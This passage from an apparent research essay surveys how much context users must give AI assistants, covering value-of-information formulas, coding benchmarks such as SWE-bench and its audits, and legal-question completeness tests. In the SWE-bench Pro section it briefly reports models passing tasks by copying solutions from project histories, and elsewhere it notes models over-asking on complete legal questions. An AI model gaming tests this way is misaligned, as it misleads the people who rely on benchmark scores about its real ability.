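| MBPP, contradictory | 12.9% | 79.7% | −66.8 |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 87.9% | 92.9% | −5.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 28.5% | 30.8% | −2.3 |

The losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are small partly because those problems include example inputs with their correct outputs. If an example shows a parser turning "03/05/2026" into 3 May, the request doesn't need a sentence about British dates. Removing words from the descriptions therefore left much of the information in the examples.

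LiveCodeBench also shows how the measure depends on a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 30.8% of the original problems, so it could not have lost more than 30.8 points however little information it received. A stronger model could lose more points from the same omission. The contradictory exercises raise a different problem because their requests contain two conflicting requirements. Their fall of 66.8 points is the largest in the table, but much of it probably comes from misleading information rather than missing information.

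Of the measures in use, this one comes closest to measuring specification need. An omission doesn't lower the score if the assistant correctly infers what the researchers removed. The score also reflects how bad the wrong guesses were, if the grading takes severity into account. A test that a program either passes or fails can't show severity, but graders using a medical rubric (a list of criteria) could deduct more marks for a dangerous answer than for a vague one.

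The size of these losses depends on how much information the researchers removed, so comparing them across domains can be misleading. For example, the loss was far larger in ClarEval than in the medical test questions from Huang and colleagues, but ClarEval used only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions, whereas the medical questions offered a list of possible answers. Anyone could make programming seem to need less context than medicine by deleting one minor requirement from each programming problem and most of the symptoms from each medical case. The same subtraction works for long research reports that graders score, with the same limitation.

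Researchers also decide what to remove, and real users may omit different things. Richter and Papadakis acknowledge that MBPP's altered descriptions are artificial, although experts checked them. The measure is also hard to apply to a request someone has typed, because the complete version exists only in the user's head, if it exists at all. Someone who hasn't yet decided on the tone of a wedding speech has no complete request to compare the draft with.

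### Value of information

The fourth measure concerns a particular question that the assistant could ask. It compares the result the assistant can expect if it asks with the best result it can expect if it answers straight away. For a question q,

Net value of q = Σ P(a) · max E[U(x) | a] − max E[U(x)] − c(q).

Here a is a possible reply to the question q, P(a) is its probability, x is an answer the assistant could give, and U(x) is how good the result would be. E is the expected value, and max means choosing the best available answer. The first term is the expected result after asking, the second is the best expected result without asking, and c(q) is the burden the question places on the user. Decision theorists worked out the idea in the 1960s for choices such as whether to pay for a test before deciding.

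For example, suppose that 5% of the people who send the ibuprofen request take a blood thinner, and the assistant doesn't know whether this user does. It can recommend ibuprofen, or it can advise against it and suggest seeing a pharmacist about an alternative. Good pain relief scores 10 points, relief delayed while the person finds an alternative scores 4, and the risk of serious bleeding scores −100. All these numbers are illustrative and have no medical authority.

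| Advice | No blood thinner (95%) | Blood thinner (5%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Avoid it and see a pharmacist | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Without asking, the assistant's best option is to recommend ibuprofen, for an expected 4.5 points. If it asks first, it can recommend ibuprofen to the 95% who don't take a blood thinner and warn the others, for an expected 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 points. The user's answer is worth the difference, 9.7 − 4.5 = 5.2 points. If we subtract half a point for the effort of reading and answering the question, the net value is 4.7, so the assistant should ask.

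Asking would not be worthwhile if only one person in a thousand took a blood thinner. Recommending ibuprofen without asking would score 9.89, and asking first would score 9.994 before the half-point deduction for the question. The gain of about 0.1 is smaller than the deduction. An assistant that applied the rule to every rare illness separately would ask very few questions, even if the user had a fair chance of having at least one of them. A single question that covers several conditions could still be worth asking.

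Value of information also differs from expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty a question removes on average. Suppose the assistant could ask whether the pain began in the morning or the afternoon, when both are equally likely and neither answer would change its advice. The answer would remove one bit of uncertainty. The question about blood thinners would remove only 0.29 bits on average, because 95% of people give the same answer. An assistant that tried to reduce its uncertainty as quickly as possible would therefore ask about the time of day first. Information gain works better in Twenty Questions, where Huang and colleagues used it to score models' questions, because the only goal is to identify the object.

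Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea to clarifying questions. Their example comes from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where someone asks for help with environment variables, which are settings that programs read. A reader could ask which version of Ubuntu the person has, who made their wifi card, or whether they are running one exact version on one type of processor. The first question is best. No reply about the wifi card would help, and the reply to the overly specific question is likely to be "no", which leaves nearly all the possibilities open. Rao and Daumé express this as

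EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a),

where p is the original post and U(p + a) is how useful the post would be with the reply a added to it. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information.

The formula doesn't subtract the result of asking nothing or the burden of asking a question. The first omission doesn't change how questions about the same post rank, and neither does the second if all the questions are equally burdensome. But without those two terms, nobody can use the formula to decide whether to ask a question at all. Rao and Daumé only wanted a ranking, so that a forum could suggest questions to people writing posts.

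The researchers trained their system on about 77,000 posts from three technical forums, each paired with a question that a reader had asked and the author's reply. The system learned which questions people tend to ask and answer, which is only an indirect sign of whether the reply led to better advice. When pairs of experts chose the best of ten questions for each of 500 posts, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. It rose to 0.87 when the researchers counted one expert's favourite as a match if the other found it acceptable. A post may often have several questions of similar value, in which case it matters little which one the assistant asks.

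*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, called REVOIR, for deciding when a language model should ask a question. The model generates several guesses about what the user wants and gives each one a weight. It then predicts how a user with each of those wishes would reply to a question, and scores the answer it could give afterwards. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks only if the result is higher than the score for answering at once.

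In one test, models planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a system that always asked. In a second test, with ambiguous factual questions, versions that tried to reduce uncertainty produced answers of similar quality but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions.

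The value of a question also depends on what happens if the assistant guesses wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of the second test in which users could correct an unsuitable answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because an attempt followed by a correction could provide the same information as asking. Someone who receives a wedding speech that is too formal can say so and get another draft, but someone who follows bad advice about ibuprofen may not discover the mistake until they are bleeding. The second term in the formula therefore has to include the chance of correcting a mistake, or it will overstate the value of asking about the speech.

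Value of information accounts for the stakes and the burden of asking, which the other measures leave out, so it can rank requests differently. The ibuprofen example has only one missing fact, but a wrong guess about it could be disastrous. However, the calculation needs probabilities and scores that nobody knows exactly. REVOIR gets them from the language model itself, and its tests used simulated users. If none of the model's guesses about the user includes a blood thinner, the calculation gives a question about blood thinners no value. The programming study had the same weakness, since every sample relied on the same wrong default.

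REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue facts that matter in combination. In the deposit example, suppose again that each of the three facts is as likely to be true as false, and that the aim is to be right as often as possible. An assistant that always answers "no" is right in seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5% of the time. If it asks one question, it becomes certain of the answer half of the time. In the other half, "no" is still the better guess and is right three times out of four, so the total is still 87.5% (50% + 37.5%). A second question doesn't change the total either. The assistant can reach 100% only if it is willing to ask all three, but if it values one question at a time, it will never ask the first, because that question alone doesn't improve its accuracy.

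## Coding: whether checkable answers reduce what the user must say

The idea that checkable answers reduce the need for context is most likely to hold in programming, because a computer can run a new program and compare its output with the expected result in seconds. By contrast, nobody can test a wedding speech on the guests beforehand. If checkable answers don't let programmers say less, they probably don't let people who ask for speeches or legal advice say less either.

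### The argument from checking

The argument has three premises:

- An assistant can run the code it writes.
- Running the code exposes wrong guesses about what the user left out.
- The assistant can correct those guesses without going back to the user.

If all three hold, the user can say less at the start. Suppose the failing test for the date parser feeds in "03/05/2026" and requires 3 May. The assistant guesses that the month comes first, runs the test and gets 5 March. It then swaps the day and the month, and the test passes without the user having to mention that the dates use the British format.

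Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the argument its best support. Wei, an AI researcher, observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

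Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely follows the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. A model learns quickly under these conditions because it can make many attempts and find out how good each one was. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly describes verifiability as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something (quoted in Willison, 2025).

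Wei's essay is about training and doesn't discuss what users need to say, but it strengthens the argument about context. A model that has practised on many programming tasks should make better first guesses. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing tests. The hundreds of tests a team has written over the years record its decisions, and an assistant can consult them by running the tests. It can also follow the rest of the codebase. If every other function puts the day first, the assistant has good reason to do the same in the date parser. In a well-tested project, a user might need only to point out what is wrong.

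Wei's condition that everyone agrees on what a good solution is isn't yet met when a request leaves out something important. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly verify that it works. Laypeople can do this because they already know what Instagram is supposed to do. If someone asks for a photo app for their running club without saying who should be able to see the pictures, a tester can confirm that the pictures load but not that the right people can see them.

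### What a test can expose

A test checks a program against a decision somebody has already made. Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. Running the code therefore exposes a wrong guess only if someone thought to write a test for it.

Suppose the only date in the parser's tests is "25/12/2026". A parser that reads the month first whenever it can, and the day first otherwise, will pass because there is no 25th month. But it will read "03/05/2026" as 5 March instead of 3 May. The assistant stops once every test passes, and the team learns of the mistake when a customer arrives two months early for an appointment. Comparing several versions of the program may not help, since Richter and Papadakis found that a model's programs often share the same wrong default.

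The best evidence on how often this happens comes from SWE-bench, a collection of tasks from real software projects on GitHub. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request), the project's code at the time, and the tests that accompanied the developers' solution. A model receives the issue and the code, and has to change the code so that the tests pass, without ever seeing them. The tests stand in for what the developers wanted, whether or not the issue stated it.

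For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers rating each one. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an engineer who has full access to the codebase but can't ask for clarification. They then rated the issue on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 meant that it was clear what a successful solution required.
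- 1 meant that there were blanks to fill in, but also a sensible way to fill them.
- 2 meant that the issue was vague and left it unclear what a successful solution would look like.
- 3 meant that the task was almost impossible to understand without further information.

The reviewers gave 38.3% of the issues a 2 or a 3. They allowed for everything an engineer could learn from the code, so this figure is closer to specification need than a count of omissions would be. It is also a high estimate, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each task. The average reviewer flagged somewhere between 13% of the issues, if no two reviewers ever flagged the same one, and 38%, if they always agreed. The reviewers also judged that the tests for 61.1% of the tasks might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks as faulty and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench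 Verified.

One of the discarded tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue's writer reported that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed anything. An engineer could make the setting work, remove it, or keep it with a warning that it would be removed later. The developers chose the warning, and the hidden test required its exact wording, which they had settled in a discussion the model couldn't see. Running the existing code would confirm that the setting did nothing, but it wouldn't show which solution the developers preferred.

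*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier screening had missed many faults. Engineers re-examined the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole collection. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test failed any program without a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't mention. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three reported problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

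These two faults have different implications for what a user needs to say. Few users would care what the function is called, so a working program that uses another name is still acceptable, and the test is too strict. But the project's maintainers wanted the two undescribed problems in the mathematics library fixed. Running the model's code against the issue as written would reveal nothing wrong, and nothing would prompt the model to look for the other two.

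Some models passed such tasks anyway because they had memorized details of the projects in training. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that Django had introduced a setting of that name around that time. Such recall can make a public project seem to need less explanation than it does, and models don't have it for a company's private code.

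OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The agents had access to each project's files so they could distinguish ambiguities that nearby code would resolve from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

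Fewer than 30% of the tasks lacked necessary context, because missing requirements were only one of four main faults. The others were tests that were too strict, tests that checked too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test required two. The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. That isn't good evidence that they had inferred the missing requirements, because lenient tests let incomplete work through, and some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

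Tests that check too little are a more direct problem for the argument than tests that check too much, because they leave wrong guesses in place. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in the forum software NodeBB that was meant to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the relevant tests still supplied an email address, so a program that refused everyone without one could have passed. In another task, the tests treated an old bug as correct. They required the program to answer "false" when asked whether 3 was "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the right answer is "true". An assistant that kept changing its code until this test passed would have put the bug back. The post covers 100 tasks and relies heavily on an AI model's analysis, so these cases are more useful as illustrations than as evidence of how common the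 problem is.

All of these issues began as messages between people who could talk to each other. OpenAI notes that maintainers and contributors often settled the details in long discussions, which the benchmarks leave out. Many of the gaps are therefore normal for this kind of request.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even a good set of tests covers only part of what a project requires. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had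 accepted. They weren't told who had written which patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and scaled the models' results accordingly, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. The maintainers turned down between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed the tests, or roughly half after the adjustment.

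The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some were poor code, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The patches that failed to fix the problem are the strongest evidence against the argument, because they had run successfully and nothing had exposed the mistake. METR also checked whether the tests rejected good patches by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid work in only one of the 27 tasks. This sample was small and not random, but in these three projects the tests seem to have passed bad patches much more often than they rejected good ones.

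Rejections for poor code are harder to interpret. An assistant can learn many of a project's standards by reading the code around the change, so missing them is often due to carelessness rather than a lack of context. Other standards may be known only to a maintainer. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them, so the standard for acceptance must vary between maintainers or over time.

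The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. That would often mean telling the assistant what the project expects, which would support the need for context. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

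### What asking the user adds

If running code could replace information from the user, an assistant with a vague issue and a working copy of the project should do nearly as well as one with the full details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary that described the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. Six models then worked in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who knew the full issue and could answer questions. The models could explore the project's files and run code in all three.

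All six models solved more tasks when they questioned the user than when they had only the summary. The largest relative gain was 74%, equivalent to rising from 20% of tasks to about 35%. Questions didn't make up for everything that was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the scores they got with the full issue, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%. The researchers had to make the questions compulsory because the models hardly ever asked any otherwise.

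Given only the summary, Claude Sonnet 4 made up for some of the missing information by searching the code at length and trying and checking several solutions. This was so expensive that the researchers ran only 100 of the 500 tasks in that setting. They found that stronger models gained relatively less from talking to the user, and suggest that current training doesn't prepare models to use what they learn in conversation. Stronger models may also work out more from the code on their own, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 would then have come much closer to its score with the full issue.

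Models asked the user for some information they could have found without them. The simulated user could tell them which files to change, for example. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of tasks when it got this information and 38% when it didn't, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 47% and 44%. Each model chose when to ask, so the tasks in each group differ, but the smaller gap for Sonnet 4 suggests that it could usually find the files itself. Almost every exchange also covered what the program should do or what the error looked like, which is harder to learn reliably from the project's files.

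A model can also fill a gap with knowledge of common practice. One of the tasks involved two-digit years, where a program has to decide, for example, whether "68" means 1968 or 2068. Qwen3 Coder, a model from Alibaba, had only the summary. It recalled a widespread rule that 69 to 99 mean 1969 to 1999 and 00 to 68 mean 2000 to 2068, concluded that the cutoff in the existing code was arbitrary, and wrote a correct solution. The user had nothing to add because programmers had already published standards for such dates. The model may also have seen this public project during training.

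The summaries probably cause a greater loss than real requests would, because GPT-4o was instructed to make them too vague to act on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contain more code and error messages than the summaries do. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a busy programmer.

### Which requirements agents miss

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark built from the original requests for 163 bug fixes and new features in 31 software projects, rather than from artificial summaries. The researchers first interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information that developers usually have to recover before they start. GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the project's code, the developers' discussion and their finished change, and listed the requirements that the request had only implied. Two of the researchers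 checked every list.

The requests averaged 301 words and still left an average of 4.53 requirements implicit. In one, a user complained that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, removed spaces from the start and end of values in tab-separated files, even with trimming switched off. The user didn't say that comma-separated files should keep working as before. The table gives the average for each kind of requirement, with made-up examples for the date parser.

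| Kind of implicit requirement | Average per task | Example for a date parser |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and scope | 1.21 | Change how the parser reads dates, not how it displays them |
| Interfaces with other code | 0.99 | Keep accepting the same inputs, so that other programs still work |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Run on the older version of Python that the team uses |
| Business meaning | 0.60 | Treat a delivery date as the last day a parcel may arrive |
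| Meaning of data | 0.54 | Return an empty value for a missing date, never today's date |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Put the new function with the project's other parsing code |

Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six recent models each. On average, they resolved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination of agent and model resolved 49.7%. A language model then assigned each failed attempt to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Depending on the combination, 24.5% to 46.0% of all attempts failed because the agent misunderstood the requirements, compared with 5.5% to 17.8% for poor planning and 7.4% to 37.4% for errors in writing the code. An agent that misread the request and also wrote faulty code counted only as having misunderstood, which makes that group look larger.

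All three agents picked up intent and scope most reliably. They did worst on code structure and the meaning of data, where Codex picked up only about 42% of the requirements for each. Claude Code's weakest area was code structure, at 54%. One might expect the reverse, since an agent can read about structure in the project's files but can't see the user's intent directly. One likely reason is that people use most of their 301 words to describe the behaviour they want, which makes the rest of their intent easier to infer. Another is that the researchers derived the requirements from the developers' own solution, and some details of its structure may be choices that no user would notice.

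When an agent misses a requirement, it therefore doesn't always mean the user should have stated it. Users don't need to spell out naming rules that appear throughout a project, even if agents often overlook them. Existing tests can also catch some of these mistakes. If OpenRefine already has a test for how it handles spaces in comma-separated files, an agent that accidentally changes that behavior will see the test fail and can reverse the change.

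### A failing test and a faster app

The request to fix the date parser can be short and still be enough because the assistant can check its answer. Unlike "make the app feel faster", the request comes with a failing test, for which someone has already chosen the input and the date that should come out. If the assistant guesses wrongly about how to produce that date, it finds out in seconds and can easily try again.

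An assistant asked for a faster app can time, to the millisecond, how long the app takes to open, scroll through a list or show search results. Suppose it cuts the opening time from 2.0 seconds to 1.2 by loading the photos later. The app measurably opens faster, but the user was annoyed by slow searches and now also has to watch the photos appear one at a time. The assistant might instead display a progress bar during searches, which could make the app feel faster and please the user even though the measured search time would not improve.

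Once the user asks for search results to appear within half a second on a three-year-old phone, the assistant can measure its progress and keep trying without help. To make that request, the user had to choose the feature, the target and the phone. They could instead let the assistant make a first attempt and then reply that the search is slow. With an app this takes little effort, and it may be easier than deciding everything in advance, but the information still comes from the user.

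## Law: what professional conventions fill in and what they cannot

People often have to add several paragraphs about their dispute when they ask a legal question, even though law has many settled practices that could reduce the context a request needs. Statutes set deadlines, courts prescribe forms, and law schools teach standard ways to set out an argument. People still have to explain so much largely because lawyers share these conventions with each other but not with those who need advice.

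### What counts as a convention

The philosopher David Lewis's influential account of convention, in his book *Convention* (1969), includes an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would find the line busy, and if both waited, neither would get through. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back while the other person waited, though the reverse would have worked just as well.

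In Lewis's account, a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention if, roughly:

- almost everyone follows it;
- almost everyone expects the others to follow it;
- almost everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do;
- people would have been just as willing to follow some alternative if the others had followed that instead;
- all of this is common knowledge, so that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

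Shared conventions of this kind can reduce how much a person has to specify. A lawyer who asks a colleague for a letter demanding the return of a deposit doesn't have to say that it should name the parties, state the sum and set a date for a reply, because both of them know what such letters contain.

A convention can fill gaps in a request only if both sides know it, so a tenant who has never seen a demand letter can't be relying on a shared expectation about its contents. An assistant can still write a good one, because it knows the usual contents and they are much the same for every tenant. Statutes fill gaps in a similar way, since a deadline for returning deposits applies whether or not the tenant has heard of it. The assistant's knowledge can therefore replace a shared convention, but only for things that don't vary with facts the tenant hasn't mentioned.

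### Form, default values and lists of facts

Some conventions settle the form of an answer. Many law students learn to write an analysis in four parts, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application of the rule to the facts, and conclusion. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a question-answering system that divides past cases into these parts to find the facts each rule depends on. An assistant that knows IRAC can organise its answer without instructions, but this saves the user very little, since few tenants would have specified a structure anyway.

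Other conventions supply a default. If a buyer and seller agree on a sale of goods but not on a price, American courts will usually set a reasonable one. If a lease doesn't mention who repairs the roof, the law in many places gives the job to the landlord. These rules reduce how much a user needs to specify, because they apply even to people who don't know they exist.

Legal rules also list the facts that decide a case, which increases how much someone has to state. The made-up deposit rule described earlier depends on three facts: damage beyond ordinary wear, a timely list of deductions and registration of the deposit. If lawmakers also required the landlord to have photographed the home before the tenant moved in, the minimal sufficient set would grow from three facts to four. The same question, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?", would then lack one more fact.

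Suppose the tenant asks a friend whether it is fair for the landlord to keep the money. The friend can answer from whatever the tenant mentions, because people have no agreed list of facts that a judgment of fairness must consider. The legal question does have such a list, so any housing lawyer could point out that an answer ignoring the registration is incomplete.

A list of decisive facts does save effort for people who know it. A lawyer describing the case to a colleague can state the three facts in two sentences and leave out how rude the landlord was. A tenant who doesn't know the list may write four paragraphs about the rudeness and never mention the registration.

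### What law students mention and other students leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much legal training affects what people include when they describe a case. They recruited 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students, and gave each student 50 real Chinese civil cases. The students read the claims and facts of each case for two minutes. Then, writing from memory as if they were the plaintiff, they described the case to a legal assistant and asked whether the court would support their claims. The outcome of every case had depended on two points of dispute, and two legal experts had identified the key detail for each point.

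The law students conveyed 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. The law students' messages were about 10% longer, averaging 174 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 158, but conveyed about 27% more key details, so the extra length explains only part of the difference. Both details appeared in 79% of the law students' messages and 56% of the others'. This comparison is more important because even one missing detail could prevent a firm conclusion.

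With only eight people per group, a few unusually careful or careless students could have shifted the averages, however many messages each student wrote. The task also differed from real life in two ways that bias the results in opposite directions. Plaintiffs know their own disputes far better than students who have read about them for two minutes. But the students worked from facts a court had already selected, while plaintiffs must decide themselves what is relevant.

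In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) cite a survey in which American federal judges and clerks reported that people without lawyers often omit important information or bury it in a long narrative. In a mock online court experiment, lay participants reported relevant details less effectively than lawyers who worked from the same facts. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, although there were exceptions in both groups.

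Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks hide this difficulty because experts have already chosen and ordered the facts in the test questions. A high score then shows how well a model reasons from a lawyer's version of a case. In about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts, at least one party has no lawyer and has to choose and order the facts themselves.

### Whether models notice what is missing

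Zhang and colleagues tested whether models notice such omissions by giving the students' incomplete messages to GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Depending on the model, only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies explicitly told the user that there wasn't enough information. Between 34% and 41% just predicted the verdict, and another 20% to 32% gave general advice that ignored the missing details.

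The remaining 27% to 35% gave general advice that covered different possibilities. In one example, a worker with unpaid wages hadn't made clear whether a boss or a foreman had employed him, and the reply explained who would owe the money in each case. A reply like that shows the user which fact matters, so the range of 4.2% to 7.3% understates how often the models dealt with the missing information.

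One of the premature predictions concerned a farmer whose neighbour's sheep had eaten his crops. He took one of her sheep in retaliation, the police mediated, and both of them signed a document. The neighbour then took 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field, and he asked whether he could sue her for their value. Kimi-K2.5 answered confidently that he could, without asking about the document's terms, which might have given her the cornstalks. The farmer had mentioned the document but didn't realise that its terms could defeat his claim.

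Zhang and colleagues built their main benchmark from 432 court judgments covering 36 types of civil dispute. A language model turned each judgment into two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one without facts that had decided the case. Legal experts then corrected both. The researchers told ten models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and to ask a question if they weren't.

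Claude Opus 5 was best at distinguishing complete from incomplete conversations, with a Macro-F1 score, which averages performance on the two types, of 0.72. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete conversations, but it also judged 39% of the complete ones to be incomplete. Most of the other models also tended to ask too much. Instructions can therefore make a model more willing to ask without making it good at judging when it needs to.

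When the researchers required it to ask a question, Opus 5 asked at least one useful question within two attempts in 74% of cases. Three leading models, including Opus 5, did worst in disputes over an amount of money. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relevant facts may be harder to identify when they consist of many small figures.

The last test was whether questions improved the models' predictions. The models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. On the scale in the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mistaking a win for a loss lowers the score more than mistaking it for a partial win.

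| Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, up to three rounds of questions | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Across all ten models, scores after questioning were on average 23.84% lower than scores for complete conversations. By the same calculation, predictions made without questions scored about 31% lower, so questioning recovered less than a quarter of the loss caused by the omissions.

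In a further experiment, Opus 5's score rose from 0.431 to 0.557 when its questions brought out the decisive facts, but fell to 0.386 when they brought out something else. An assistant that asks questions without knowing which facts matter can therefore do worse than one that asks none.

The benchmark covers only Chinese civil law, and its conversations are synthetic. The experts also made sure that every omission was serious enough to prevent a definite conclusion. The 23.84% is therefore an estimate of the loss that remains when decisive facts are missing, and many real questions will leave out less.

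### Testing whether a legal question is complete

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models developed by the information company Thomson Reuters, includes a test called Query Sufficiency. A model has to identify the one to six elements that a legal question lacks. One question, about a goat, leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the animal.

Suppose a goat has eaten a neighbour's vegetables. Some American states expect owners to fence their animals in, while parts of others leave it to the neighbour to fence them out. Someone other than the owner may also have been looking after the goat, which affects whom the neighbour can claim against. Anyone can follow the story without knowing where it happened or who was looking after the goat, so it doesn't look incomplete to a reader who doesn't know the law.

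The scoring gives more weight to recall, the share of missing elements that the model finds, than to precision, the share of its suggestions that are correct. *InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind called F2. With P for precision and R for recall,

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

Suppose a question lacks four facts. An assistant that names three of them along with six irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.75, for a score of 0.60. An assistant that names only one missing fact has perfect precision but scores 0.29. The score gives more weight to recall, which suits law because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a missed fact.

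*InsufficiencyBench* contains 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete versions, which practising attorneys annotated. None of the ten leading models tested scored above 0.46, and the median model found 44% of the missing elements. Each model either hedged on complete and incomplete questions alike or assumed the missing facts without saying so. Query Sufficiency probably uses the same incomplete questions, since it also has 144 and the two projects share several researchers. The two tests therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

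*PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring replies from simulated legal consultations and found that models often failed to link events to their legal consequences or to ask about the evidence for key facts. According to *DLawBench* (2026), models perform worse with the clients who most need guidance, and may base their analysis on a client's mistaken view of the law.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked four attorneys to assess ten chatbot conversations each, based on real cases in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The attorneys similarly complained that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots didn't learn enough about people's situations and goals, and gave muddled advice that could have brought those people to the attention of officials seeking to deport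 them. At other times, the chatbots asked for sensitive information they didn't need. Forty conversations are too few to show how common these failures are, but they do show that a chatbot can know some law without knowing what to ask a client.

### The place decides which rules apply

An assistant needs to know where a legal dispute arose, because the location determines which other facts it needs from the user. In California, a landlord has 21 days after a tenant moves out to send an itemised list of deductions from the deposit, so an assistant needs to know when the tenant left and when the list arrived. In England, a landlord normally has to protect the deposit in an approved scheme within 30 days of receiving it, and may owe the tenant a penalty for failing to do so. An assistant therefore needs to ask about the scheme in England but not in California.

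Users may not realise they need to name the place. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied what models do when users leave it out. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on topics such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Mandarin, under three sets of instructions. An annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's institutions each one assumed.

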